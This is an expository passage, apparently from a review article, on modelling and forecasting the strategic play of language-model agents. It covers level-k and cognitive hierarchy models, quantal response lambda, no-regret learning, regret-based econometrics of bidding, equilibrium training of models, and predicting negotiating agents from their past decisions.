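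The one change in *cognitive hierarchy* models is that a player at level k believes the others are spread over all the lower levels, not just the one directly below. The usual version assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is e^(−τ) τ^k / k! and the single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps. If tau is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 percent of opponents to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, so it expects an average of 40 and picks about 27.

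To fit a level-k model, the analyst estimates what share of choices comes from each level and how often players at each level make errors. Fitting a cognitive hierarchy model can be as simple as finding the value of tau with the lowest log loss.

Foster didn't fit either model to the replies, but they look a lot like level-1 and level-2 play. At the smallest of the three prizes, Row's two actions earn the same against a coin-tossing opponent, so a level-1 Row has no reason to prefer either. At that prize, with reasoning on, all six AI models chose whichever action came first in the prompt in at least 96 percent of replies. At the largest prize, they chose the big-prize action, as level-1 and level-2 players would.

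Column's replies also fit a model of limited reasoning. A level-2 Column expects Row to go for the prize once it exceeds the smallest size, so a further increase gives Column no reason to change. Four of the models played Left less often at the middle prize than at the smallest, then changed by under three percentage points at the largest. Equilibrium predicts a fall from 25 to 12.5 percent between the middle and largest prizes. Nemotron 3.5, a small open-weight model, behaved like a level-1 Column, which expects Row to choose either action with equal probability and is therefore indifferent. Its share of Left stayed near 47 percent, and it chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its replies as Column. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna moved gradually, playing Left 33.6 percent of the time at the middle prize and 23.1 percent at the largest.

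### The record with people

These theories have done well at predicting human play. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five of them on held-out games, using 13,863 choices from ten earlier studies. Nash equilibrium with a fitted error rate did worse than all five on all but two datasets. *Quantal level-k*, which combines limited steps of reasoning with noisy responses, did best overall. QRE, which includes only the noisy responses, beat plain level-k on some datasets and lost to it on others.

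A model can predict well even if its parameters don't measure what their names suggest. Economists had recommended a tau of 1.5 for cognitive hierarchy models, but when fitted to Wright and Leyton-Brown's data, it was between 0.51 and 0.59. Some parameters of quantal level-k took values that made no sense as descriptions of how people think, and a model with fewer parameters predicted better.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, ran a much larger test, generating 2,416 games with two actions per player and collecting 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people, who got no feedback between games. They trained a neural network to predict choices from the payoffs, with no theory of strategy built in. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the network scores 100, Nash equilibrium scored 24, and a model with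 one step of reasoning, noisy responses and an aversion to risk scored 82.

To find out what was missing, Zhu and colleagues let the parameters vary from game to game, using further neural networks to set them from the payoffs, and the score rose to 97. It was still 96 when they fixed the number of steps at two and let only the noise vary. Most of the missing accuracy therefore came from differences in how difficult the games were, since people found the best response more reliably in simple games than in complicated ones. Even for humans, one fixed lambda leaves out something important, but a rule that adjusts lambda to each game can recover most of it.

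### Whether a level carries over to another game

Researchers have fitted the same theories to language models. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 plays of each. They fitted truncated QRE, which assumes, as cognitive hierarchy does, that players reason at different levels, and adds that players at higher levels respond more sharply to payoffs. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, all built for extended reasoning, led in most games.

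Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave six models the beauty contest and two other games and asked for 100 independent answers in each condition. The three reasoning models generally showed more steps of reasoning than the three standard ones. OpenAI's o1 appears in both studies, so comparing its estimates gives a rough idea of how stable a model's level is.

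| Study | Game | Fitted tau for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kader and Lee | Beauty contest, target two-thirds of the average, 11 players | 4.42 |
| Kader and Lee | Same, with 2 players | 7.09 |
| Kader and Lee | Same as the first, but target four-thirds of the average | 0.95 |
| Kader and Lee | Two-player guessing game with unequal targets | 2.84 |
| Jia and colleagues | Zero-sum game | 4.74 |
| Jia and colleagues | Game with a temptation to defect | 0.14 |
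| Jia and colleagues | Same, with a higher punishment | 0.07 |

The two studies define tau a little differently, but tau varies greatly within each. The highest value comes from the two-player beauty contest, which requires the least thought about the opponent. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always nearer the lower number, so a player who picks zero can't lose, whatever the other player picks.

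The four-thirds version is stronger evidence against the theory. Its equilibrium is 100, and a player starting from 50 gets there in three steps (67, 89, then the ceiling). If o1 could reliably take four steps, it should have reached 100 easily. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. Teo (2026) argues more generally, in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, that language models retrieve known solutions to famous games, so their errors need not come from limited reasoning as people's do. Teo offers no new data, but the drop from 4.42 to 0.95 is what we would expect if Teo is right.

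Low values in the games with a temptation to defect have a different cause. In a prisoner's dilemma, every level above zero defects, so more steps don't change the choice. A model that cooperates on purpose therefore gets the same low score as one that chooses at random. QRE has a similar limit there, since no lambda makes cooperation more common than defection. Granite 3.1 MoE, with only 3 billion parameters, had the highest score of all 22 models (3.90) in the game where o1 scored 0.14, but this is weak evidence that it reasons more deeply than o1.

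Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games to avoid such ambiguities. They first showed that a common negotiation game doesn't avoid them. Two players divide a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap, so the best response to any claim is to take exactly what it leaves. A level-1 player therefore claims what a level-0 player left, and a level-2 player claims what the level-1 player left, which is the same as the level-0 player's claim.

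In one of their replacements, two players each ask for a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for asking for 2 less than the other, or 8 extra for asking for 1 less. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10, so every level has its own action. In another game, five players sit in a ring and the correct answers go up and down (20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and so on), so a model can't succeed by subtracting a constant at each step.

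Zhang and Sarkar tested four models in four such games, against opponents at levels 0 to 9. When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models gave exactly the right answer in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent, but was within one level in over 90 percent. Its individual reasoning steps were correct, but it usually took one too few.

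The models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Accuracy stayed above 80 percent in the 50-to-70 game but fell to between 10 and 18 percent in an auction and below 3 percent in a bargaining game. Against a level-0 opponent, they often identified its action correctly but then reasoned several steps too far.

These models can evidently reason through many steps when told how many are needed. A low fitted level in another game may therefore reflect what a model expects of its opponent, or which answer it remembers, rather than how far it can reason. This makes it hard to use a level fitted in one game to predict play in another. A forecaster would need to know what the agent believes about each new opponent, and in many deployments nobody tells the agent who it is facing.

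### Whether play changes during a match

A fitted level might still be useful within one repeated game if it stays constant. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argued that the level does stay constant. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, temperature (how randomly a model picks its words), numerical precision, training and prompt wording. The models played a one-shot beauty contest and a ten-round public goods game.

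In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, or 1.6 in total, so the group gains 0.6 tokens while the contributor loses 0.6. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Contributions also didn't drop when prompts made the final round explicit, with one exception that Teo treated as noise.

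These results show that the models failed to follow the human pattern, but they don't show that the models reason at a fixed level. A best-responding player contributes nothing in this game, so every level above zero gives the same prediction. Teo measured depth by how closely a model matched what others gave, which reflects reciprocity more than strategic reasoning. In the beauty contest, the inferred level depends on the assumed starting point. The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature, which is less than one step from 50 but exactly two steps from 100.

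Kader and Lee had groups of 11 copies of a model play ten rounds of a beauty contest, and showed them the average after each round. When the target was two-thirds of the average, every model's guesses fell, and all but Gemini 1.5's came close to zero by the last round. The reasoning models got there faster.

The two findings can be reconciled. Suppose a player takes only one step of reasoning in every round but starts from the previous average instead of from 50. A group of such players would guess 33, then 22, then 15, and would be below 1 by round ten. Their play moves nearly all the way to equilibrium because the starting point falls each round, even though their level stays the same. In a public goods game, players who match the last average keep contributions where they are. A useful forecast for a repeated game therefore needs a rule for how past play affects the next decision, which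 a fitted level doesn't provide.

The prompt can also shift the estimated level of reasoning. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) fitted levels to six models from 2024 in 15 games. The averages ran from about 0.7 to 1.1 and changed little when a model faced a different opponent, as the view requires. But adding a record of past rounds to the prompt raised the average level of all six, and DeepSeek's model went from 0.66 to 1.46. Letting the models first discuss the game with an adviser, another copy of the same model, lowered the level for five of them.

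### What lambda measures

Lambda multiplies payoffs in the QRE formula, so its value depends on their units. Wright and Leyton-Brown pointed out that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by a constant changes what QRE predicts for a given lambda. Stating payoffs in dollars instead of cents makes every number a hundred times smaller, so lambda must be a hundred times larger to give the same prediction. Some studies treat lambda as a measure of rationality, although a difference in lambda may reflect nothing more than a difference in units.

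Converting all prizes to cents solves this when only the units differ, but not when the stakes themselves change. If lambda were a fixed trait, multiplying every prize by ten would have the same effect as multiplying lambda by ten. In the 9-to-1 game, raising lambda from 0.1 to 1 would raise the predicted probability of Up from 0.60 to 0.89. Foster tried base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, and no tenfold increase moved any model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. To fit such steady behaviour, lambda would have to shrink by roughly the same factor as the prizes grew.

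One remedy is to measure payoffs relative to the range in each game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported a version of lambda scaled this way. This assumes that the agent cares about the relative size of prizes, not their absolute size. That seems reasonable for hypothetical dollars in a prompt, but less obviously right for an agent whose operator has told it to protect a large account more carefully than a small one.

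Another problem is that the fitted lambda depends partly on the language model's temperature setting. When a language model picks its next word, the probability of each candidate is proportional to exp(score / temperature), which has the same form as the QRE formula. If the scores rose in proportion to payoffs, halving the temperature would double lambda without any change in the model's reasoning. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) measured the effect in a single-player task where a language model had to infer which of two boxes a coloured ball came from. The fitted lambda was 8.93 at a temperature of 1, 13.25 at 0.5, and infinite at zero.

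An operator can change an agent's temperature in seconds, so a lambda describes the agent only at the temperature where it was measured. The number of reasoning steps seems less sensitive to temperature. Kader and Lee tried temperatures from 0.25 to 0.75 and found little effect on the models' strategic reasoning.

Lambda also depends on what the analyst assumes the agent believes. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Pechon-Elkins and Chun assumed that every model began by expecting its opponent to cooperate half the time and then updated that expectation by a fixed rule. A model with different expectations could get a low lambda even if it always chose the best action given those expectations. They therefore treat lambda as a summary of the data and do not compare it with lambda values for humans. In their bluffing game, a propensity baseline predicted held-out choices at least as well as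 every QRE they tried.

### Beliefs inside the model

QRE and level-k both describe a player that forms a belief about its opponent and responds to it, perhaps noisily. Researchers usually see only the player's choice. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) also looked for the belief in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that use the numbers inside the model just before it answers to estimate a hidden fact about the game, such as how often the opponent plays each action.

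In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked directly. But changes in the decoded beliefs matched new evidence less closely as the games went on. In repeated games with two actions, Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the decoded belief with the change required by Bayes' rule. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round ten, and the models increasingly underreacted.

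The models also made poor use of their decoded beliefs, and would have earned more in about 95 percent of games by playing a best response to them. Llama's play closed only 34 percent of the payoff gap between random choice and the best possible play. When the researchers altered the models' internal numbers to push the belief in a chosen direction, play in these games moved the expected way in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance.

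A probe can find information in a model's internal state that the model never uses as a belief. A similar formula applied directly to the history in the prompt estimated the opponent's mix of actions almost as well as the probe did. The payoff result is therefore best read as a failure to exploit a pattern that simple counting would reveal. The prompt for these games also asked for only a single letter, so the result may not hold for models that reason in writing first.

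Even so, the findings show how a fitted lambda can mislead. These models would look noisy by that measure, but some of the apparent noise comes from slow updating and some from a preference for particular letters. Foster found strong letter preferences when models answered immediately. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F, and Nemotron chose one 48 points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. No value of lambda or k predicts either difference, because the payoffs are the same under both labels.

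## The view that the learning process is what to model

Lambda and the number of reasoning steps describe how an agent plays at the time of measurement, and for language models both change with the game, the history and the prompt. Some researchers therefore model the learning process that produces the play. In their view, an agent acts as it does because an update rule made some actions more frequent and others rarer as it interacted with particular partners. Someone who knows the rule and the partners can predict how play will change, whether and when it will settle, and how a new partner will affect it. The equilibrium of the final game can't provide these predictions, because it's the same for agents with very different histories.

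*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews this approach for economists. Assuming rationality has helped economists predict the behaviour of people and firms, and Hartline proposes low regret as the corresponding assumption for algorithms. The requirement is weak enough that simple programs that know nothing about their opponents meet it, as does a perfect best responder.

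### What low regret requires

Suppose an agent chooses among k actions in each of n rounds. Let u_t(a) be what action a would have earned in round t against the others' actual choices, and let a_t be the action the agent took. Its average regret is

(1/n) × [max over a of (u_1(a) + … + u_n(a)) − (u_1(a_1) + … + u_n(a_n))].

A learning rule has *vanishing regret* if this amount falls to zero or below as the rounds go on, whatever the other players do. No deterministic rule has this property, because an opponent that can predict the rule's next action can make that action yield nothing and the alternatives yield a positive payoff.

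The standard rule that does achieve this is *exponential weights*. Every action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the agent multiplies each action's weight by a factor that increases with the payoff the action would have earned, and it then picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. Suppose there are two actions, and a payoff of 1 doubles a weight while a payoff of 0 leaves it unchanged. If the first action would have paid 1 in three rounds and the second in only one, their weights are 8 and 2, and the agent picks the first with 80 percent probability. With a smaller, well-chosen multiplier, expected regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n), where h is the largest possible payoff.

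After 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 4 percent of the largest payoff for a seller with 100 possible prices. It applies only if the seller finds out what every price would have earned, but most sellers see only the profit from the price they charged. For a standard learning rule that uses only that profit, the bound is 56 percent after 10,000 rounds and takes about 1.7 million rounds to fall to 4 percent. These are worst-case figures, so a real seller may learn much faster.

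### How much low regret allows

Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret for every player leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Suppose one past round is picked at random. A player's expected payoff in that round is its average payoff over the whole run, and the expected payoff of a fixed action is what that action would have averaged. The most a player could gain by committing to a fixed action is therefore its regret. If every player's regret is at most ε, none could gain more than ε from such a commitment.

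Hartline shows how loose this can be with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties are very costly:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −6, −6 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | −6, −6 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −6, −6 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. They tie in a third of rounds, and each averages −2. Suppose instead that Row wins every round, playing each action a third of the time. Column then averages −1, but any fixed action would have averaged −2 against Row's even mix, so Column has no regret. This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Across all such equilibria of this game, a player's average can be anything from −2 to 1, and the Nash equilibrium is the worst for both players.

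A stricter measure, *swap regret*, rules out this pattern. It is how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Whenever Column played Scissors, Row played Rock, so switching every Scissors to Paper would have turned those losses into wins. If no player has swap regret, play is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which nobody would gain by deviating even after learning which action the pattern assigns them. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any low-regret rule into one with low swap regret by running a separate copy of it for each action.

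### Cycles and exploited learners

Suppose two players of the no-tie game take turns best responding to each other's last move, starting with Row on Rock and Column on Scissors. Column switches to Paper, Row to Scissors, Column to Rock, Row to Paper, Column to Scissors and Row to Rock. They repeat these six steps forever and never tie. Each player uses each action a third of the time, as in Nash equilibrium, so both the equilibrium forecast and the propensity baseline give every action a probability of 1/3 and have a log loss of 1.10. A forecaster who knows the update rule predicts every move correctly and has a log loss of zero.

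More cautious rules can cycle too. In the early 1960s Lloyd Shapley found a game in which players who best respond to each other's average past play go through ever longer cycles. More generally, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game if it is *uncoupled*, meaning that a player uses its own payoffs and the others' behaviour but not the others' payoffs. Most learning algorithms are uncoupled, since a firm rarely knows what its rival earns.

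Roughly, a player that is already best responding has to keep its current strategy, because the others may be best responding too, in which case play is at equilibrium. At a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between its actions, so if it alone drifts slightly, it is still best responding. Its learning rule therefore doesn't correct the drift, and in some games the other players' reactions move play further from equilibrium. Rules with random experimentation and enough memory can eventually find an equilibrium, but Hart and Mansour showed in 2010 that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of players. Players can reach a correlated equilibrium much faster.

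Small details of the learning rule matter even where convergence is possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compared three rules on Kuhn poker, a three-card game whose equilibria are known. One got stuck well short of equilibrium because it treated all the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, whatever the opponent had bet. *BluffJAX* (2026) notes that self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, makes cycling worse because the agent learns from data it produced.

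The partners matter as much as the rule. In the next game, which follows an example in Hartline's review, the first payoff in each cell goes to a leader and the second to a learner:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The learner always plays the action with the best total so far. The leader plays Up for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. Then the leader switches to Down. Left's total reaches zero after 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn it more, but Middle's total is still low from the first 500 rounds. The leader earns 2 per round for the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round overall. No fixed mix of actions would have earned the leader more than zero against a learner that best responded to it. The learner ends with no regret, since no fixed action would have earned it more,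 but its swap regret is large, because it would have earned more by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

Simulations also show how a partner can disturb learning. In one run of *AI-Farol* (2026), a low-regret agent's average regret declined smoothly towards zero against three of four types of partner. The curve was very different against the fourth type, whose own policy had not yet stabilised.

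### Working back from bids to values

A search engine records what advertisers bid but not what a click is worth to them. Economists usually infer those values by assuming that bids are in equilibrium. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) made the weaker assumption that advertisers have low regret. They also assumed that an advertiser's value per click, v, stays the same. Their method requires each round's bids, the rules for ranking and charging advertisers, and the probability of a click in each position.

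The analyst replays the auctions with one advertiser's bids changed to a fixed alternative and everyone else's left as they were. This gives the change in the advertiser's clicks, ΔP, and in its costs, ΔC. If its regret is at most ε, then every alternative bid must satisfy

v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε.

Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for $60. In the replay, a steady higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $90, and a steady lower one 70 clicks for $36. If the advertiser has no regret, it values a click at no more than $1.50, because otherwise the 20 extra clicks would have been worth more than the extra $30 they cost. It also values a click at no less than $0.80, because otherwise it would have done better to give up 30 clicks and save $24. If the analyst allows a total regret of $6, the range widens to between $0.60 and $1.80. Testing more alternative bids can narrow the range. Sometimes no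 value fits with zero regret, and the analyst then looks for the smallest regret that makes some value possible.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's Bing. They chose accounts that changed bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software. For each listing (an ad with its own bid), they inferred the advertiser's value by picking the one that implied the least regret relative to the best fixed bid. Advertisers bid about 60 percent of their inferred value on average. Around 30 percent of listings had almost no regret, and regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 percent.

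Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the bidders with higher regret were still learning. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because nobody outside the firms knew the bidders' true values. The method picks the value that gives each bidder the lowest regret, so actual regret may have been higher.

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check the estimates because they had assigned the values. In their experiment, 120 people in groups of five competed in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes, with values from 21 to 45 coins per click. Half the groups played under a payment rule that makes it optimal to bid one's true value, and the other half under the rule common in search advertising, where bidding less can earn a player more. Players kept changing their bids until the end, and under the search advertising rule only 13.3 percent of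 auctions fitted the equilibrium that one standard method assumes.

| Payment rule | Method | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidding is optimal | Least regret | 23.4% |
| Truthful bidding is optimal | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Common in search advertising | Least regret | 25.5% |
| Common in search advertising | Best response to average conditions | 28.9% |
| Common in search advertising | Equilibrium in each auction | 30.6% |

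Only the gap between least regret and the last method was statistically significant. The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, but an error of about a quarter is still large. The error was also uneven across players. In the second half of the session, players with the highest value lost less than 6 percent compared with their best fixed bid, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. The low-value players bid too much, apparently because they disliked losing, and the method overestimated their values. High regret is therefore not a reliable sign that a bidder is still learning. All the players were human, so it is unknown whether bidding software has a similar bias.

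An analyst can also use the range of possible values to forecast what an agent will do. In *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with changing public costs and fixed private values. Their algorithm keeps every set of values that is consistent with the agent's past choices and an assumed limit on its regret. It then predicts the action that would be best under the largest share of those sets. A wrong prediction rules out some of the sets, so serious mistakes can't go on for long.

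Alaei and colleagues proved that the total regret of the predicted choices is at most about k⁴ × log T times the limit on the agent's own regret, where k is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. With ten actions, k⁴ is 10,000, so the guarantee is very loose. It also limits how much payoff someone would lose by acting on the predictions, but not how often the predictions are wrong. If an agent is nearly indifferent between two actions, this algorithm can predict the wrong one half the time with almost no loss of payoff. Evidence from real auctions is more encouraging. Hartline reports that Gali Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis used regret-based methods to predict bids and did better than classical methods when conditions such as supply changed.

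### How much a weak assumption can predict

How much low regret rules out depends on the game. Column can lose every round of rock-paper-scissors without regret, but in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, low regret rules out frequent cooperation. Defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so every cooperative move adds at least 1 to total regret. An agent with an average regret below 0.05 must therefore cooperate in fewer than 5 percent of rounds. This prediction is as sharp as the Nash prediction, and it doesn't require the agent to know anything about its opponent.

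The assumption of low regret is also wrong for many language models. The seven models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested cooperated so often that their average regret was at least 0.89 per round. But regret is calculated with the partner's past moves held fixed, as if the partner would have kept cooperating with a player that always defected. Against a partner that answers one defection with permanent defection, steady cooperation earns far more than constant defection. Low regret is therefore a poor description of agents that take their partners' reactions into account. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) instead uses losses under strategies that depend on the history of play.

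Knowing the actual update rule narrows the forecast much further, as in the six-step cycle. Firms know the update rules of the bidding programs they wrote, but how a language model responds to a record of past rounds depends on its training on text and tasks that may have had nothing to do with the game. Defenders of this view can still predict such an agent if they know its training or can train it to learn in a way the theory covers.

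### Training language models on games

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) notes that ordinary language models struggle even with simple repeated decisions, and proposes penalising a model directly for its swap regret during training. If training settles at certain points, the equilibrium guarantee applies to the resulting model's repeated play. The analysis covers only a single-layer model, while large language models have dozens of layers.

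Other researchers train models directly on the answers. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that models rarely reached equilibrium in classic games before further training, but reached it much more often afterwards. In poker, copying experts wasn't enough for professional-level play, so *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tests rewards based on a solver's regret calculations.

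Training on single decisions can carry over to whole games. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to choose single moves in a board game and then played full games. It no longer made illegal moves, and 77 percent of its moves were optimal. It still lost 84 of 154 games, all to stronger models, because one bad move can undo several good ones.

A harder test uses games larger than any in training. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on random zero-sum games with two or three actions per player. They trained one version on equilibria computed by a solver. They trained another without solutions, giving it a higher reward the less the players could gain by deviating from the strategies it proposed. An answer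 counted as a success if the players' average gain from deviating was below 10 percent of the payoff range.

| Success rate | 2 actions | 3 actions | 5 actions | 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, best of four answers | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Solver answers, best of four | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Solver answers, first answer | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Reward only, best of four | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |
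| Reward only, first answer | 77% | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| Always pick the action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |

Before training, the model knew the answers to textbook games but failed on games given as unnamed tables of numbers. Training clearly taught it something that carried over to larger games. But when only its first answer counted, even the version trained on solver answers did only slightly better than a simple rule of thumb in games with five or seven actions, and it did worse in games with six (23 against 28 percent). The best-of-four figures depend on having a program that can check which answer is closest to equilibrium.

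The solver-trained model solved about 1 percent of random games with 12 actions, but 95 percent of 12-action games that Nie and colleagues had made by adding nine clearly inferior actions to a three-action game. It had apparently learned to discard bad actions and solve the smaller game that remained, which doesn't help when a game can't be reduced this way. The model only had to write down the equilibrium probabilities. Choosing actions at those rates is a separate skill, and the models that Foster tested were bad at it.

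Nie and colleagues avoided a common form of self-play because they proved that it can't work in their setting. If one answer serves as both Row's and Column's strategy in a zero-sum game, a reward of r in one role comes with −r in the other. When training pools the two rewards, they cancel and the model learns nothing about strategy. Using separate copies of the model avoids this problem. They cite one project that does this, MARSHAL (2025), whose self-play training improved results on games not used in training. Better results against other players don't by themselves show that a model plays closer to equilibrium.

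The broadest study of transfer suggests that equilibrium training improves play in some new games and worsens it in others. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) trained 49 language models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, on the equilibria of 15 games, using a separate copy of the model for each game. They then tested every copy on the other 14 games, with the names removed and the action labels shuffled. The pair of games explained 77 percent of the variation in transfer, and the choice of model explained only 3 percent.

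Training on the prisoner's dilemma helped in two other games where the selfish action is always best, but not meaningfully in Harmony, where the cooperative action is always best. The best all-round training games were Chicken, an entry game and pure coordination, but part of their benefit may have come from teaching models to hedge by splitting their probability evenly between actions. A model that does this makes a moderate error in almost any two-action game but avoids the largest errors. In games with several equilibria, Caiata and colleagues used the mixed one as the target, which in pure coordination means tossing a coin. By this measure, a model that hedges moves closer to equilibrium, although two such models playing pure coordination would choose different actions half the time.

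Caiata and colleagues found that two features of games partly predicted transfer to a game left out of the analysis. The features are how much a game's equilibrium requires a player to randomise and how much the best response depends on the opponent's action. Measures from earlier work on the structure of payoffs did not predict this transfer. However, the two features are identical for the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony, so a forecaster would also need to know which action the training had favoured.

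## The view that an agent's past decisions are the best predictor

AI agents are much easier to study than people. A researcher can run an agent thousands of times, clear its memory between runs, and return it to the same situation with one detail changed. Zhu and colleagues got about 19 decisions from each person in their experiment on two-action games. Han, Huynh and colleagues recorded 40,000 decisions from each of five language models for *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). On this view, forecasters with records like these should fit a flexible statistical model to an agent's past decisions. They don't need a theory of how agents reason or learn, and should use game theory only to choose what to record.

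That choice takes some thought. Suppose an agent and its partner both cooperate through ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The record fits an agent that always cooperates. It also fits *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, and *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its own last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Another hundred rounds like these wouldn't help. Game theory points to the missing observation, which is how the agent replies to a defection. The researcher can get it by scripting a partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating:

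| Agent's rule | First move after the defection | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect | Cooperate |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defect | Defect |

(An agent that never forgives a defection would match the bottom row too, and it would take a second scripted defection to tell them apart.)

The propensity baseline is the simplest forecast from an agent's records, but it predicts the same frequencies of choices in every situation. A better predictor learns how the agent's choices vary with the offer it faces, the rounds remaining and its partner's past moves. It can also use other agents' records to fill gaps in that agent's own.

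### Predicting an unfamiliar negotiator

A company that negotiates with another company's agent can't run that agent thousands of times or see its model, prompts or code. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well a handful of earlier games can predict such an agent's next decision.

They used two games. In bargaining, two agents divide a sum of money. One proposes a split and sends a message with it, and the other accepts or rejects the split. After a rejection they swap roles, and in most versions the money is then worth less to at least one of them. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for one item, and the agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it or walk away. The method has five steps.

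1. The training data come from almost 62,000 games among 13 language models from six companies, all released in 2024 or early 2025. These agents had identical prompts and differed only in the underlying model.
2. The test agents are 91 programs that students wrote for a hackathon in December 2025. All of them ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but they had different scaffolds, meaning the prompts, control code and fallback rules around the model. For each test agent, the predictor gets K complete earlier games, with K between 0 and 16, and must predict decisions in the agent's other games.
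3. Each decision becomes one row of a table. About 25 columns describe the game, including the round, the current offer and up to five previous offers with the replies to them. Other columns summarise the messages and identify the agent.
4. A small language model, the "observer", reads the public state of the game and the dialogue up to the decision. Shapira and colleagues discard its answer and add its *hidden state*, the numbers inside the model just before it answers, to the row.
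5. TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained to fill in missing entries in tables, receives up to 3,000 rows from the training agents and the rows from the K games. It then predicts whether the test agent will accept an offer, or what it will offer next.

Equilibrium theory gives an exact prediction for some of these games. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that if the money loses 10 percent of its value per round for both players, both know this, and there is no final round, the first proposer keeps 52.6 percent and the other player accepts at once. The students' bargaining games lasted six rounds on average. Some of that delay may have been rational, because agents often didn't know how fast the money was losing value for the other side.

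For acceptances, Shapira and colleagues measured accuracy by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if the forecasts were 0.8 and 0.4 for two accepted offers and 0.6 and 0.1 for two rejected ones, the predictor ranked three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

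AUC measures only how the forecasts are ranked. Halving all four forecasts would leave it at 0.75, although the log loss would rise from 0.54 to 0.73. A propensity baseline always scores 0.5 because it gives every offer the same probability. An AUC above 0.5 therefore shows that a predictor has learned which offers an agent prefers, but not that its probabilities are right.

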